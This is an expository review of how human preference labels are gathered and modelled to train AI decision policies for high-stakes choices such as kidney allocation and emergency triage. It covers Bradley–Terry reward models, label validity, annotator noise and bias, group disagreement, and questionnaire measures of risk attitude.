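# Sources and validity of human preference data for training AI decision policies in high-stakes settings

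## What a preference label is and what must be true for it to be valid

AI systems increasingly make or recommend decisions about people, such as which patient receives a donated organ, which casualty a medic treats first, or what a sick person should do next. A system's decision policy is the rule or trained model that maps a situation to an action. Engineers can write a policy by hand or train it on examples with known right answers. Where people disagree about the right answers, engineers can train it on human preferences instead. The training data then consists of preference labels, which are recorded human answers or acts that developers take to show which of several options is better.

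### Decisions without an agreed right answer

Suppose one kidney becomes available and two otherwise similar patients could receive it. Patient A has three dependents and has waited one year. Patient B has no dependents and has waited seven years. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) used pairs like this one in interviews with 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation, reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Doctors can estimate how long each patient would live with the transplant, but medical facts don't determine how much three dependents should count against six more years of waiting. The interviewees appealed to conflicting values, such as helping whoever gains most, helping whoever has the most urgent need, and treating childless people fairly. On the two pairs that all of them saw, 14 of 20 and 12 of 20 chose patient A.

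Emergency medicine has the same problem, with less time to decide. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on such decisions in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Its manager, Matt Turek, called a decision difficult when trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values all affect the choice. A medic with time to treat only one of two casualties may face such a decision, since one experienced medic might treat the more badly wounded and another the one more likely to live. Turek contrasted this with driving, where developers can train and test against fixed signs and rules of the road.

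A preference label such as "A should get the kidney" can only be checked against more human judgement, whereas anyone can check the label on a photograph of a cat by looking at the photograph. A DARPA programme therefore planned to compare triage algorithms with the spread of experts' decisions, a method borrowed from medical imaging. Radiologists can disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the spread of outlines that experts draw.

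### From an answer to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a three-step process for training language models on human preferences. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which learns to score each option. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

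A kidney policy can be trained in fewer steps because it doesn't have to generate text. A researcher shows the pair above to a participant, who picks patient A. The researcher stores a label that records the two sets of features and the choice of A, but not the participant's reasons. Some of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed counted dependents only as "some" or "none", and others cared mainly about young ones. Some took waiting time to mean urgency, while others took it to mean years of illness or saw it as a matter of fairness. People with any of these views could produce the same label. The reward model is then trained on many such labels. A hospital could use it to score every eligible patient, and the policy would be to offer the kidney to the highest scorer.

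A label is also only a comparison. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is the better of those shown and may still be wrong. If both patients were poor candidates for this particular kidney, the label would look the same.

The standard bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a judge prefers A to B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two options, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Suppose the reward model adds 0.4 to a patient's score for each dependent and 0.1 for each year of waiting. Patient A scores 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.3, and Patient B scores 7 × 0.1 = 0.7. The gap is 0.6, and $1/(1 + e^{-0.6})$ is about 0.65, so the model predicts that a judge would prefer A about 65 times in 100. The probability depends only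 on the gap, so adding 100 to both scores would not change it.

Training estimates the weights from the recorded choices. For each label, the computer calculates the probability that the current weights give to the option the person chose, and takes minus the logarithm of that probability as a penalty. The penalty is 0.44 if the participant chose A and 1.04 if the participant chose B. Training then adjusts the weights to minimize the average penalty over all the labels.

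The 0.65 is a forecast of what people will choose, not the probability that A ought to get the kidney. The number can be the same whether every participant wavers or 65% firmly favour A and 35% firmly favour B. The scores can also be wrong when people do not choose as the formula describes. A policy that always takes the higher score gives A the kidney every time, despite the 65–35 split. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) accordingly treats a reward model as a target for optimisation and not as an accurate picture of human values.

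### Five sources of labels and what each depends on

In questionnaires, people state their values and priorities directly, such as how much waiting time should count. In comparisons of hypothetical cases, they choose between invented patients. For a choice experiment, the researcher builds these cases by varying a fixed list of features. A vignette is a short written case that the participant answers as if it were real. In expert ratings, experts judge what an AI system has produced. For example, a doctor reads two replies to a patient's question and marks the better one or scores each. In simulators, participants make decisions in a staged situation, with a manikin, an actor or a screen, and researchers record what they do. The last source is records of real decisions, such as treatment logs or driving data, where the choices had consequences.

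An answer about an invented case can guide a real decision only if the case is realistic, meaning it matches the real decision in its facts, options and stakes. Stakes are the hardest to match, because a survey participant's answer doesn't affect whether a real patient gets a kidney. Researchers call the gap between hypothetical answers and actual choices hypothetical bias. *Heterogeneity in preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, a choice experiment on care for people with several chronic diseases, lists it among the main concerns about the method.

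For simulators, the corresponding requirement is fidelity, or how well the simulation reproduces whatever drives the real choice, including cues, time pressure and consequences. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* (Lamé and Dixon-Woods, 2020) describes the aim as getting participants to react and behave as nearly as possible as they would in the real situation. *From Realism to Learner Engagement* distinguishes physical fidelity (resemblance in look and function) from emotional fidelity (the feelings the scene provokes) and contextual fidelity (whether events unfold as they would in a clinic). It also cites evidence that simulations with limited physical realism can still produce emotional and bodily responses comparable to real ones. Because "fidelity" is a loose term, Hamstra and colleagues proposed replacing it with "physical resemblance" and "functional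 task alignment", a proposal that appears in *The impact of contextualization on immersion in healthcare simulation*. For preference labels, functional task alignment probably matters more than physical resemblance, so a crude screen with a running clock may reveal more about triage than a lifelike manikin without one.

Response consistency is whether a person gives the same answer to the same case on different occasions and under equivalent wordings. Researchers test it by repeating questions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) presented the same pairs of kidney patients to participants in different sessions. In some choice experiments reviewed in *Preferences of women for maternal healthcare services in low-income and middle-income countries*, researchers repeated a question within the survey and counted how often people picked the same alternative.

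The five sources depend on these conditions to different degrees:

| Source | Realism | Fidelity | Response consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Partly: a general priority has to hold up in actual cases | No | Yes |
| Comparisons of hypothetical cases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expert ratings of model outputs | Partly: the expert judges a text and may never meet the patient | No | Yes |
| Simulators | Yes | Yes | Yes, though repeats are costly |
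| Records of real decisions | Built in, if the log holds what the decision-maker knew | No | Yes, though the same case rarely comes back |

### Reliability and validity

Consistency is one form of reliability. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what its users want it to measure.

A label can be reliable without being valid. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". Given two replies to a frightened patient, this rater will consistently choose the more factual one. If the developers wanted to know which reply would comfort the patient, they have measured the wrong thing, and repeating the question will not reveal the mistake. They would have to find out how raters understand "helpful". Trained professionals can show a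 similar gap. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) report that emergency physicians answered similar cases consistently in a trauma simulator, but they found no clear correlation between the physicians' thresholds for transferring patients in the simulator and in their own practice.

Inconsistent answers are also less valid, but not necessarily worthless. Ghafouri and colleagues hold that someone who picks A over B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference, which developers can measure and defensibly train on. The Bradley–Terry formula represents it as a score gap of about 1.1. The formula cannot distinguish genuine wavering from the answers of people who have no view, or from answers that flip with the order of the options. On this account, labels measure preferences well when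 raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold views that persist, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. A choice between a clear reply and a garbled one plausibly meets all of these conditions, but a choice between two kidney patients is much less likely to.

Validity also depends on the use. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) illustrates this with the PSA blood test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer, positive results lead to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help. The test remains useful for monitoring men already treated for prostate cancer. Likewise, kidney labels that are good enough to break ties between medically equal patients might be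 a poor basis for ranking a whole waiting list.

Testing specialists therefore treat validity as a hypothesis and collect evidence for and against it. The psychologist Samuel Messick proposed five kinds of evidence in 1989, and the main US professional bodies for educational research and psychology adopted the framework as their standard in 1999 and again in 2014. For a kidney survey they would look like this:

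- Content: whether the cases and answer options represent the decision at issue. A survey that leaves out medical urgency fails here. *Developing a validity testing plan for a patient-reported outcome measure* also puts wording, format and the way of administering the questions under this heading.
- Response process: what people think and do as they answer. Participants who explain their choices aloud can show whether they read waiting time as need or as fairness.
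- Internal structure: how the answers relate to one another. Reliability belongs here.
- Relations with other variables: whether the answers go together with the measures they ought to go together with, such as the same person's decisions in practice, and not with unrelated ones.
- Consequences: the good or harm that follows when someone acts on the results, for example if a policy trained on the survey moved kidneys away from one group of patients.

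Messick's framework gives little help in deciding which evidence to collect first. Cook and Hatala recommend Michael Kane's later scheme for that purpose. It takes the inferences in order, from a single observation to a score, then to performance across the whole test, then to real life, and finally to a decision. For answers to invented cases, the step to real life is the biggest concern, and repeating the survey cannot test it.

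### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose, in a questionnaire or a hypothetical case. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from choices that have real consequences. Measuring either one accurately does not settle which one a policy should follow.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) leaves open whether to infer people's preferences from what they do or from what they say. People are sometimes mistaken about their own preferences, which is a reason to look at what they do. They may also want a system to do better than they do themselves, which is a reason to listen to what they say. For example, a doctor who tends to see the loudest patient first probably would not want a triage program to learn that habit. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also objects to relying on behaviour,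 because behaviour mixes people's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, and a record of choices does not show which is which.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared how well AI agents predict people's preferences from their choices and from their written instructions. In the study, 267 US adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, with a chance of real payment, and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent saw a person's choices, another saw the instructions, and both predicted what that person would pick in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%, a difference of less than half a question per person. An agent needed only two past choices to match the accuracy of the written instructions. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the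 choices, so much of the difficulty was in putting a preference into words. The agent with the choices predicted better for about half of the subjects, and the agent with the instructions did for a quarter. When asked which agent should act for them, subjects picked the better one no more reliably than chance.

This is decent evidence that people's choices predict their later choices, but much weaker evidence about what a kidney allocation policy should learn from. The experiment took revealed preference as its standard, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched what the person went on to choose, even if the person regretted that choice. The subjects were also gambling only over their own small payments, so their choices couldn't harm anyone else.

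Some authors would aim at neither. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe "deep" preferences, which would best satisfy a person's deeper values, but set them aside as the hardest to elicit. Others have proposed "laundered" preferences, corrected for bias. *Full-Stack Alignment* replies that any such correction needs a standard from outside the preferences for what counts as a bias. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and denies that preferences should be the basic target of alignment. The view it opposes assumes, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that fitting AI to preference data is a sound way to make it safe. If the first assumption is false, a policy trained on valid labels could still aim at the wrong thing.

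## What reward learning assumes about the people who answer

The Bradley–Terry formula is a theory of how people choose, and it assumes that all judges share one set of scores. If people don't choose this way, training still produces scores, but the theory's interpretation of them no longer holds.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in that case, with enough data, the fitted scores are those whose predicted choice rates come closest to the observed ones, with more frequent pairs counting for more. The predictions can match the observed rates exactly only if the odds multiply. For example, if people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they have to prefer A to C by 4 to 1.

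Groups can break this rule. Suppose a third of a hospital committee ranks three patients A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, as they would be if the committee had no preferences. One person's answers can also form a cycle when different features decide different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out.

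### Slips and strength of preference

Take one person who always means to choose patient A but slips 15% of the time, by misreading a line or clicking the wrong button. Training looks for the score gap $g$ at which the formula predicts her recorded choices:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} = 0.85 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73$$

A second person agrees with her completely about the patients but slips 1% of the time. His gap is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.60, so he appears to care more than twice as much as she does. No finite gap would be large enough to fit someone who never slipped.

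*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) sets out two ways to model careless answers. In one, a person answers some questions at random and the rest properly. Someone who guesses on 30% of questions gets half of those guesses wrong, which produces the 15% slip rate above. The other model scales every score gap by how committed the person is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a version of this that divides the gaps by a "temperature". Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so the chance that people label a pair correctly might fall from 90% to 75%.

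Temperature does little harm to a policy that always picks the option with the highest score. In the kidney example, a patient scored 0.4 for each dependent and 0.1 for each year of waiting. At a temperature of 2, the fitted weights are halved to 0.2 and 0.05, but a dependent still counts as much as four years of waiting, so every patient keeps the same rank.

Random slips are nearly as harmless if they are symmetric. Let $p$ be the rate at which people mean A, and suppose each answer flips with probability $\varepsilon$ whichever patient they meant. The recorded rate is

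$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$, so the preferred patient in each pair stays preferred. But larger gaps shrink by a greater proportion. With 15% flips, a true gap of 0.6 becomes 0.41, a true gap of 3 becomes 1.49, and no gap can come out above 1.73.

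Reward learning can misjudge people's priorities when they make more mistakes on some features than on others. Suppose a survey shows dependents as a single number and urgency as a table of laboratory results. Other things equal, a participant always prefers the patient with dependents and always prefers the more urgent patient, but she mistakenly picks the other patient in 1% of the questions about dependents and 15% of those about urgency. The fitted weights are 4.60 for dependents and 1.73 for urgency. If the survey never set the two features against each other, the policy will give the kidney to a stable patient with dependents over an urgent patient without them. The model will predict that she agrees about 95 times in 100, even though she might always put urgency first.

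### Errors that lean one way

Slips can turn a majority into a minority only if one group slips more often than the other. Suppose 55% of people mean to choose B. Those who mean A slip 5% of the time and those who mean B slip 20% of the time, perhaps because the layout puts A's dependents in bold at the top. A's share of the labels is then 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.20, or about 54%. The fitted gap is 0.15 in favour of A, when accurate answers would have given 0.20 in favour of B, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong result look more certain.

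*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews two models of biased judges. In FactorBT, a judge sometimes ignores the items themselves and chooses by something irrelevant, such as the items' position on the screen. In BARP, each judge adds a bonus or a penalty to the score of every item from a certain group.

The two kinds of lean need different remedies. Suppose the gap is 0.6 in favour of patient A, and people add 0.8 to whichever patient appears on the left. If B is always on the left, the gap becomes −0.2 and B wins 55% of the time. If the researcher randomises the sides, A wins 80% of the time on the left and 45% on the right, or about 63% overall. Randomising turns the lean into a symmetric error, and the fitted gap is 0.52, slightly too small. Randomising does not remove a bonus that depends on the patients themselves, such as when judges favour people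 whose jobs resemble their own. Either kind of lean matters most when the gap is small, since a lean of 0.8 can reverse a gap of 0.6 but not a gap of 3.

### Groups that disagree

A firmly divided group and a group whose members all waver can produce the same score gap, as the 65–35 kidney forecast showed. For a 60–40 split, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in both cases. Asking everyone the same question twice would tell the two groups apart. Nobody in the divided group would switch answers, but if each person had an independent 60% chance of choosing A each time, 48% would switch.

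Preference datasets often don't record who gave which answer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no number of anonymous comparisons is enough to determine which option has the higher average score across people. Suppose 60% of people score A above B by 4.6, and the other 40% score B above A by 4.6. The average gap then favours A by 0.92. If the minority cares twice as much, so that its gap is 9.2, the average favours B by 0.92. But A's share of the labels only falls from 59.8% to 59.4%, and the same change would occur if people in the majority chose B by mistake slightly more often.

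A model fitted to pooled preferences ranks options by their Borda count, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the option to a randomly chosen alternative from the dataset. The ranking can therefore change when the researcher changes the mix of alternatives, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for the answer options of 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and found that a different mix could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

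The Borda count can also favour an option that nobody feels strongly about. In one example, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average score but come first in the pooled ranking.

Linking two labels from the same person allows a partial correction, because it shows how much the difference in value between the options varies from person to person. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, instead use how long each answer takes, so they don't need to know who gave it. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold. A stronger preference reaches it sooner. If everyone has the same threshold, choices and response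 times together identify the average preference, even when each person answers only once. On simulated data and a dataset of choices between money now and money later, the method did about as well as one that was given the threshold in advance, while a model fitted to choices alone remained biased.

That shared threshold is a strong assumption for kidney patients. Someone may take longer to answer because the decision is grave or the case notes are long, rather than because their preference is weak. A hospital may also not want stronger preferences to count for more. Shirali and colleagues themselves say that how to combine people's scores is a social and policy question.

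Large reward models don't necessarily reproduce the 0.41 either. They score new text from its features and are rarely trained on the same pair many times. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that the gap between such models' scores for the two texts in a pair was similar whether annotators disagreed or agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. A developer therefore can't rely on a small gap to identify controversial cases.

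### Comparing courses of action

When a task involves a series of decisions, as driving and treating a patient do, a researcher may ask people to compare two clips, or segments, of a system at work. Each segment is a sequence of situations and actions. The reward model assigns a reward to every step, so the researcher has to assume how people combine those rewards when they judge a whole segment.

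The usual assumption is partial return, meaning that people add up the rewards within the clip. For clips $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ with step rewards $r_t$:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r_t \,-\, \sum_{\sigma_2} r_t\right)}}$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge regret instead, or how far each action fell short of the best one available:

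$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1)\right)}}$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the total reward that perfect decisions would earn on average from situation $s_t$ onwards. $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the same total if the system first takes action $a_t$ and acts perfectly afterwards. When each action has only one possible outcome, regret simplifies to the best total available at the start of the clip, minus the sum of the rewards in the clip and the best total available at its end.

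In a hypothetical example, an ambulance is five minutes from hospital, and the reward is −1 for each minute on the road. Two clips each show two minutes of driving, one towards the hospital and the other away from it.

| Clip | Rewards in the clip | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the hospital | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Away from the hospital | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

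Partial return scores the clips equally, so it predicts that people will split evenly, whereas regret predicts that about 98% will prefer the first. In a more alarming example from Knox and colleagues, one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the car about to crash because its clip stops before the damage.

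The choice of preference model also determines what can be learned from the labels. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers, covering every pair of clips, are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They proved that the regret model is identifiable, whether or not people make mistakes. The partial return model is not identifiable because it fails this test in three situations.

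If people never make mistakes, their preferences may not reveal whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of earning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better by half a point on average, but it would be worse by half a point if the prize were 9. People who judge by partial return, the total reward in the segment they see, would give the same answers for both prizes, because they rank winning above safety and safety above losing. If they make mistakes at the rates the Bradley–Terry model predicts, their answers do differ, but they would choose safety over the win only about 17 times in a million when the prize is 11 and 123 times in a million when it is 9.

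Partial return also fails when a task can end early or late. Adding 2 to every step's reward leaves the difference in return between two clips of equal length unchanged. In the ambulance example, this addition changes the reward from −1 to +1 a minute, so the best policy is never to arrive.

The last failure occurs when people compare clips of a single step, and developers usually treat a language model's reply as a single step. These comparisons can't show how much later rewards should count relative to immediate ones, and that weighting can change which policy is best.

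Judging by regret requires people to recognise a good action when they see one, which is harder for a lay person watching a medic than for another medic. They also have to separate the decision from luck, since a sound treatment has zero regret even if the patient dies. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by regret or by partial return, depending on training and on how the researcher asks. In a small simulated delivery task, regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did.

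### What the labeller thinks the system can do

The regret formula assumes perfect decisions after the clip ends, which a real system won't make. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the perfect policy in the formula with the policy the labeller imagines the system will follow. Its example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland.

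Suppose a car can take a cliff road, worth 10 if it stays on the road and −100 if it falls, or an inland road worth 4. A labeller who thinks the car falls 1% of the time values the cliff road at 8.9 and prefers it. If the car actually falls 10% of the time, the cliff road is worth −1. The labeller has the same goals as the developers, but misjudges the risk and so gives a label that trains the car to take the wrong road.

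Dandekar and colleagues argue that a labeller's ideal belief about the system is the one whose labels lead to the best policy that training on the given clips can achieve. Labellers therefore shouldn't assume that the system is perfect or picture it as it is now. If a labeller's estimate of an action's long-run value is off by $\delta$, the paper shows that the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, an error of 1 can lead to a loss of up to 10. The proof assumes error-free labels on single steps and a policy that obeys all of them.

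A test of the idea used simulated labellers on a 7 × 7 grid with two cliff squares, varying how often the agent moved at random and how often the labeller thought it did. When the agent moved at random half the time, the average return was −7.4 if the labeller knew this and −8.5 if the labeller assumed the agent never moved at random. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels, but at the 10% level, assuming no random movement worked better.

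People's beliefs seem to affect their labels. Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a simulated car driving well, others the car crashing, and others no video. They then asked everyone to compare 15 pairs of clips, each with one faster and one more cautious clip. The analysis covered 138 people and included only the answers they were extremely confident about. Those who saw the crash favoured caution more than those who saw good driving, but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who saw no video.

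### How much a wrong model of the person can cost

Nobody has an exact model of human choice, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. Both concern rewards inferred from what people do, a method suited to records of real decisions, and neither carries over directly to comparisons.

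The discouraging result covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any dataset and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person who behaves within that margin of the assumed model in every situation, but whose true reward is still far from the inferred one. The example is contrived, because this person departs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset.

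The encouraging result limits the average error when behaviour responds smoothly to reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. On the right side, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's actual behaviour $\pi^*$ is from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$. Halving that mismatch halves the bound. The constant $c$ reflects how sharply behaviour depends on the reward, so if people would act much the same under many different rewards, $c$ is small and the bound is loose. Hong and colleagues also had ten people play a moon-landing game, and the inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model more closely matched their play.

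*Human irrationality* (2021) suggests that the kind of error matters more than its size. In its simulations, treating every person as merely noisy did far more damage than irrationality did when the computer modeled it correctly. If a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward without seeing the large one further off, the noisy model infers that the person thinks the small reward is nearly as good.

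### Giving each person their own parameters

A natural reply to all this is to model the inconsistency. Shejole and colleagues give each judge $s$ a competence parameter $\beta_s$:

$$P(A \succ B \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_s (r_A - r_B)}}$$

At $\beta_s = 1$ the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula, at 0 the judge guesses, and at −1 the judge systematically picks the worse option. The algorithm alternates between raising $\beta_s$ for judges whose answers fit the current scores and recalculating the scores with more weight on those judges. It doesn't need questions with known answers. A sliding scale also fits real annotators better than a filter that throws out bad ones, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in one dataset varied by degree, with no separate cluster of careless people.

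The model can now account for the earlier example of two people who both mean to choose A but slip 15% and 1% of the time. It can give them the same score gap and set the second person's $\beta$ about 2.6 times higher. But this assumes that they care equally. The data determine only the product of $\beta$ and the gap, so a product of 1.73 could come from a gap of 1.73 with $\beta$ at 1 or a gap of 3.46 with $\beta$ at 0.5.

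Economists who study choice experiments have argued over the same problem for years. People whose weights are all larger than other people's may be more careful or may care more, and their choices alone don't show which. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, concluded that models said to separate noise from strength of preference were only fitting more flexible distributions. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, concluded the same about several popular models.

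Negative values of $\beta$ are riskier. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses them to reverse the labels of experts who consistently give the wrong answer, so that those labels still provide information. But reversing every score and the sign of every expert's $\beta$ fits the data equally well, so the method needs reliable experts to outnumber the consistently wrong ones. With such a majority, it found the right direction for the scores in about 99% of simulated cases.

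That works for robot tasks with a known goal, but it could be disastrous for kidney allocation. If the two sides in the earlier 60 to 40 split disagree in the same way on every pair, the model can fit their answers almost perfectly by giving the majority a $\beta$ of 1 and the minority a $\beta$ of −1. It then treats the minority's considered votes for B as mistaken votes for A, and wrongly infers that the group almost unanimously prefers A.

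*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which describes a mental-health dataset labelled by clinicians, takes a more cautious approach. It fits an offset and a slope for each clinician and restricts the slope to between 0.5 and 2, so the fit can reduce a clinician's influence but never reverse it. The stated aim was to remove a little noise while keeping most of the differences between clinicians.

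Another option is to fit a separate set of scores for each type of person. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) reports a toy experiment that recovered two annotators' separate preferences without recording who gave which label, but the experiment started with the correct two-person model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types in general, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more options.

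Person-level parameters cannot correct for an error that everyone shares. If all the participants skip the table of laboratory results, they will agree, every $\beta$ will be high, and urgency will get almost no weight. A researcher who suspects a particular bias can add a term for it, as FactorBT does for screen position. But if everyone favours younger patients, researchers cannot tell from the labels whether that preference is a prejudice to remove or a value to respect.

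## Questionnaires that ask people for their values and priorities

Researchers can ask people directly whether they endorse a preference for younger patients. On an importance scale, people rate how much something such as waiting time or safety matters. In a self-rating, they describe a general tendency, such as how willing they are to take risks. They can also report past conduct, such as how often they drank alcohol in the last seven days. Developers can't tell from any of these answers which of two patients should get a kidney, so they have to convert the answers before a policy can use them.

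### From a rating to a weight

Importance ratings have no natural unit, so unless the questionnaire states the range of each feature, the developer chooses the trade-off between features. Suppose a participant rates waiting time 80 out of 100 and dependents 40, and the developer divides each rating by the feature's range. If waits run from 0 to 10 years and dependents from 0 to 5, each year and each dependent gets 8 points, so one dependent counts as much as one year. If the longest wait is 20 years, the same ratings give each year only 4 points, and one dependent counts as much as two years.

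People also use rating scales differently, and some rate everything highly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely that person's ratings spread. If someone's ratings average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, a rating of 95 for safety becomes a relative priority of 1.5. The correction doesn't work for people who give every item the same rating, as 33 of the study's 1,396 participants did.

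### One question about risk

The best-known self-rating comes from a German household survey. *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) analyses the 2004 round, which covered 22,019 people. Interviewers asked respondents whether they were generally fully prepared to take risks or tried to avoid them, and respondents answered on a scale from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). Five more questions used the same scale to measure willingness to take risks in driving, money, sport and leisure, career, and health.

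People who gave higher answers were more likely to report several risky behaviours, even after the analysis adjusted for age, sex, height, parents' education, wealth and income. The table shows how many percentage points more common each behaviour was when an answer was one standard deviation higher. For the general question, one standard deviation is about 2.4 points on the answer scale.

| Behaviour | Share of people | General question | Question on the matching area |
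|---|---|---|---|
| Household owns stocks | 34% | +2.9 | +11.7 (money) |
| Plays sport at least monthly | 66% | +6.1 | +14.3 (sport and leisure) |
| Self-employed | 8% | +2.4 | +3.6 (career) |
| Smokes | 29% | +3.7 | +6.0 (health) |

The question about the matching area always predicted behaviour better than the general question, but the general question was the best predictor across areas. Willingness to take financial risks, for example, had no detectable relation to smoking. An earlier version of the study, by Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2005), found that the general question also predicted traffic offences and migration. Respondents reported these behaviours themselves, so people who like to seem bold could have exaggerated both their willingness and their conduct. Exaggeration is a less plausible explanation for the results of a check on 450 other people, whose answers to the general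 question predicted their choices in lotteries with real payouts.

Answers about different areas of life had correlations of about 0.5, so one answer accounts for about a quarter of the variation in another. Dohmen and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation. That combination captured about 60% of the variation in all six answers, which is consistent with a common underlying willingness to take risks, though a habit of ticking high or low numbers would also raise this figure. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* summarises a separate study by Frey and colleagues, which used 39 measures and attributed about half the variation to a general factor.

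On average, respondents rated their willingness to take risks at 4.4 in general but only 2.9 for health. A medical policy based on the general question would probably take more risks than patients say they want.

A developer who wants a precise number can convert an answer into a coefficient of relative risk aversion, $\rho$, which controls how quickly extra money loses its value to a person:

$$u(w) = \frac{w^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

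Here $u(w)$ is the value the person places on wealth $w$, and at $\rho = 1$ the formula becomes the logarithm of $w$. Dohmen and colleagues estimated that an answer of 0 from someone with no wealth corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 2.9, and that each extra point on the scale lowers $\rho$ by 0.381. An answer of 5 therefore gives a $\rho$ of about 1. Suppose two people with no other wealth each hold an investment that is equally likely to end up worth 200,000 or 50,000 euros. According to the formula, the person who answered 0 would swap it for a guaranteed 69,000 euros, while the person who answered 5 would want a guaranteed amount of about 100,000.

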